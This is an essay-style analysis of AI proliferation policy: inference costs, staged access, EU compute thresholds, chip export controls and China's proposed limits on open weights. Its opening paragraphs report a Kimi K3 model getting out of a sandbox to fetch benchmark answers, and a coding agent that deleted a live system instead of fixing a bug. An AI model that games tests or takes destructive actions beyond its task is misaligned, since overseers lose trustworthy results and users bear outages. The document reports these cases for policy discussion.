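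Open-weight models sometimes get round restrictions. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a test in which the research firm Frontier Security tried to keep Kimi K3 off the internet but blocked only incoming traffic, so the model fetched the benchmark's answers from a public website. It did not attack anyone, and the firm's chief executive described this as gaming the test rather than a technical exploit. The example is mild, but the model's developer, Moonshot, can't correct the behaviour in copies people have already downloaded.

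An agent can also cause harm without escaping. According to Bollinger and colleagues, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful. Cheaper inference is likely to make such accidents more common, because companies will run more agents without hiring more people to watch them.

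### Defenders and the price of the newest abilities

Defenders can buy the same cheap tokens as attackers, and they have some advantages. They have the source code, they can start looking for flaws before the software is released, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. In The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument helps Moonshot gain users, but it is probably right about the old systems, whose owners are seldom among the first to get access to a restricted model.

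But inference is only part of the cost of defence. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders also pay for monitoring, training and emergency work, and none of this gets cheaper as fast as tokens do. A town council could scan its website for a few dollars and still have nobody to fix the flaws it found.

The newest capabilities may also remain too expensive for most attackers for a while. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what would happen if developers improved their models mainly by having them use more computation on each task, rather than by training larger ones. Stolen weights would then be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay for the computation. Open-weight models would be less useful and less dangerous for the same reason. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, the chips that had trained a new model could run only a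 hundredth as many copies of it at once.

Access would also become less equal. Ord thinks that for a short time a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of help from AI, but that people who can pay for more inference will now get better answers. A criminal with $850 to spend would fall behind a government with $850 million, which is reassuring if the government is using AI to defend against attacks.

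This protection weakens as prices fall. Cutting the inference cost of the imagined attack on a city's water supply from $10 million to $1,000 would require a 10,000-fold fall in price. That would take less than four years if prices fell 13-fold a year, Roodman's rate for benchmark questions, or about 18 years if they fell 40 per cent a year, Zhu's rate for list prices.

Many kinds of harm also require skills, materials, accomplices or luck that no model supplies, so not every new benchmark record means that a model can enable more harm. These requirements offer less protection against groups that lack only a skill the model does provide.

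### Staged access

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was a form of staged access, in which a developer gives trusted defenders a model before everyone else. For hacking, this has given defenders a head start of a few months.

But the developer has to choose whom to trust, and it tends to favour large organisations it already knows. A hospital that writes some of its own software may learn about the danger without getting a tool to deal with it. Staged access also fails if the developer doesn't notice how dangerous its model is, or if a thief copies the weights.

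Moonshot tried a compromise between open and closed release with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express, it removed hacking-related data from the model's training and said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified those figures. The weakened model still outperformed its predecessor. Keeping dangerous skills out of a model seems more durable than teaching it to refuse, because users have less to unlock. But a score of 81 per cent suggests that the model kept most of the skill, probably because finding flaws in a program is so similar to ordinary programming.

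### Training thresholds

Some laws single out models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra obligations for its developer. Such a threshold is attractive because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model.

Inference scaling weakens the EU's threshold for training computation. Ord uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. By this rule, with 10,000 times the usual inference, it would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, about 63 times the threshold. Ord cautions that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a while. But developers have been raising that limit quickly,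 and OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

Better algorithms also weaken the computation threshold. If training a model to a given capability takes a third as much computation as it did the year before, a capability that takes 3 × 10^25 operations now will take 10^25 next year, and soon afterwards a new model could have it without reaching the threshold. Gomes notes that models small enough for people to run at home may also fall below the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards falls below it too, because this takes very little computation.

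Legislators could also count inference, but Ord notes that the law would then have to regulate how someone uses a model rather than the model itself. That is much harder to check. The existing threshold still covers most of the companies likely to encounter a new danger first, and Pilz and colleagues think overseeing them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But this oversight can't do much about people who download the resulting models a few months later.

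### Controls on chips

Governments can also restrict the hardware. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that puts limits on selling American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Such a rule matters for inference as well as training, because someone who can't buy a server may try to rent one abroad.

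Smuggling and efficiency gains both weaken controls on chips. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers. If the computation needed for the same work falls by two-thirds each year, the amount of work a stock of smuggled chips can do triples each year without another shipment. Controls on data-centre chips also don't cover the gaming cards that already run smaller models. Ord adds that inference is easier than training to spread over many sites, so a government that watches only the largest data centres will miss some of it.

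The strongest open-weight models still need a server, which gives cloud companies some power over who runs them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies check who their customers are and look for suspicious activity. Gomes would go further and build checks into the chips themselves to confirm what kind of work they are doing. He acknowledges that older chips would lack this feature and that it raises questions about civil liberties. I would add that the feature could be used to monitor journalists as well as terrorists.

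### Limits on open weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work on open-weight models only if they apply at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the decision to publish, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

In October 2026, China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, proposed rules that would restrict exports of the weights and source code of some of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The criteria include having at least two trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports a further threshold of 10^26 operations and says foreigners could still use the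 models through their developers' services.

China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to stop malicious groups from attacking critical infrastructure. American AI companies express the same worry, and the Chinese government has little interest in helping promote those companies' products. But the ministry also has other interests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries.

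The draft may not restrict open weights very much. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. A pre-export registration system took effect immediately, but Moonshot still published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, so a licensing law might face a constitutional challenge.

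Critics say that restrictions on open models protect the companies already in the lead. Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the American government to consider restricting the release of open models built by copying other companies' models without permission. This would also protect their closed models from some cheaper competitors. The companies may have a fair commercial complaint about the copying, but the restriction they reportedly asked for would not cover an equally dangerous model built without copying. A rule aimed at danger would have to apply to any model that exceeded a set level of danger in tests, including one from an American company.

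Gomes makes a different objection, the "open-weight paradox". He argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private copies, where nobody can audit what they do. The restriction would then reduce oversight more than danger. It would also hurt countries that can't train their own models. He cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips.

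His evidence for displacement is mixed. The smuggling case shows that some buyers will break the law to get chips. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden public AI tools, but employees' secret use of chatbots for office work is a poor guide to what a terrorist would do. If no developer anywhere published weights at the newest level, people evading a restriction would have to use an older model, so the restriction would at least delay their access to newer capabilities. One country acting alone can't prevent publication everywhere, so his argument is strongest against national bans. The supervised alternatives he recommends would be useful even if the bans worked.

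### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should put less effort into stopping the spread of AI and more into resilience, society's ability to prevent or absorb harm no matter who has the technology. They think many defences belong outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to 50,000 strangers.

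The great advantage of this approach is that a repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker uses Claude, DeepSeek or no AI at all. The money also isn't wasted if the companies turn out to have exaggerated, because hospitals needed better security even before Mythos.

But resilience takes time to build, and much of the cost falls on organisations with no money or staff to spare. Some defences are also intrusive. Pilz and colleagues point out that protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages. Staged access gives defenders some of the time they need, but a few months won't be enough to replace the control system of an old pumping station.

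In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investment in defence can keep up, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, which would require far more international agreement than exists now. Their objection applies less to defence against hacking, where a defender can often remove the flaw an attacker would use. In biology, some of the best defences work before an attack, by making the materials harder to get. A DNA supplier that screens orders hinders an attacker whichever AI model he used, unless he can find a supplier that doesn't screen.
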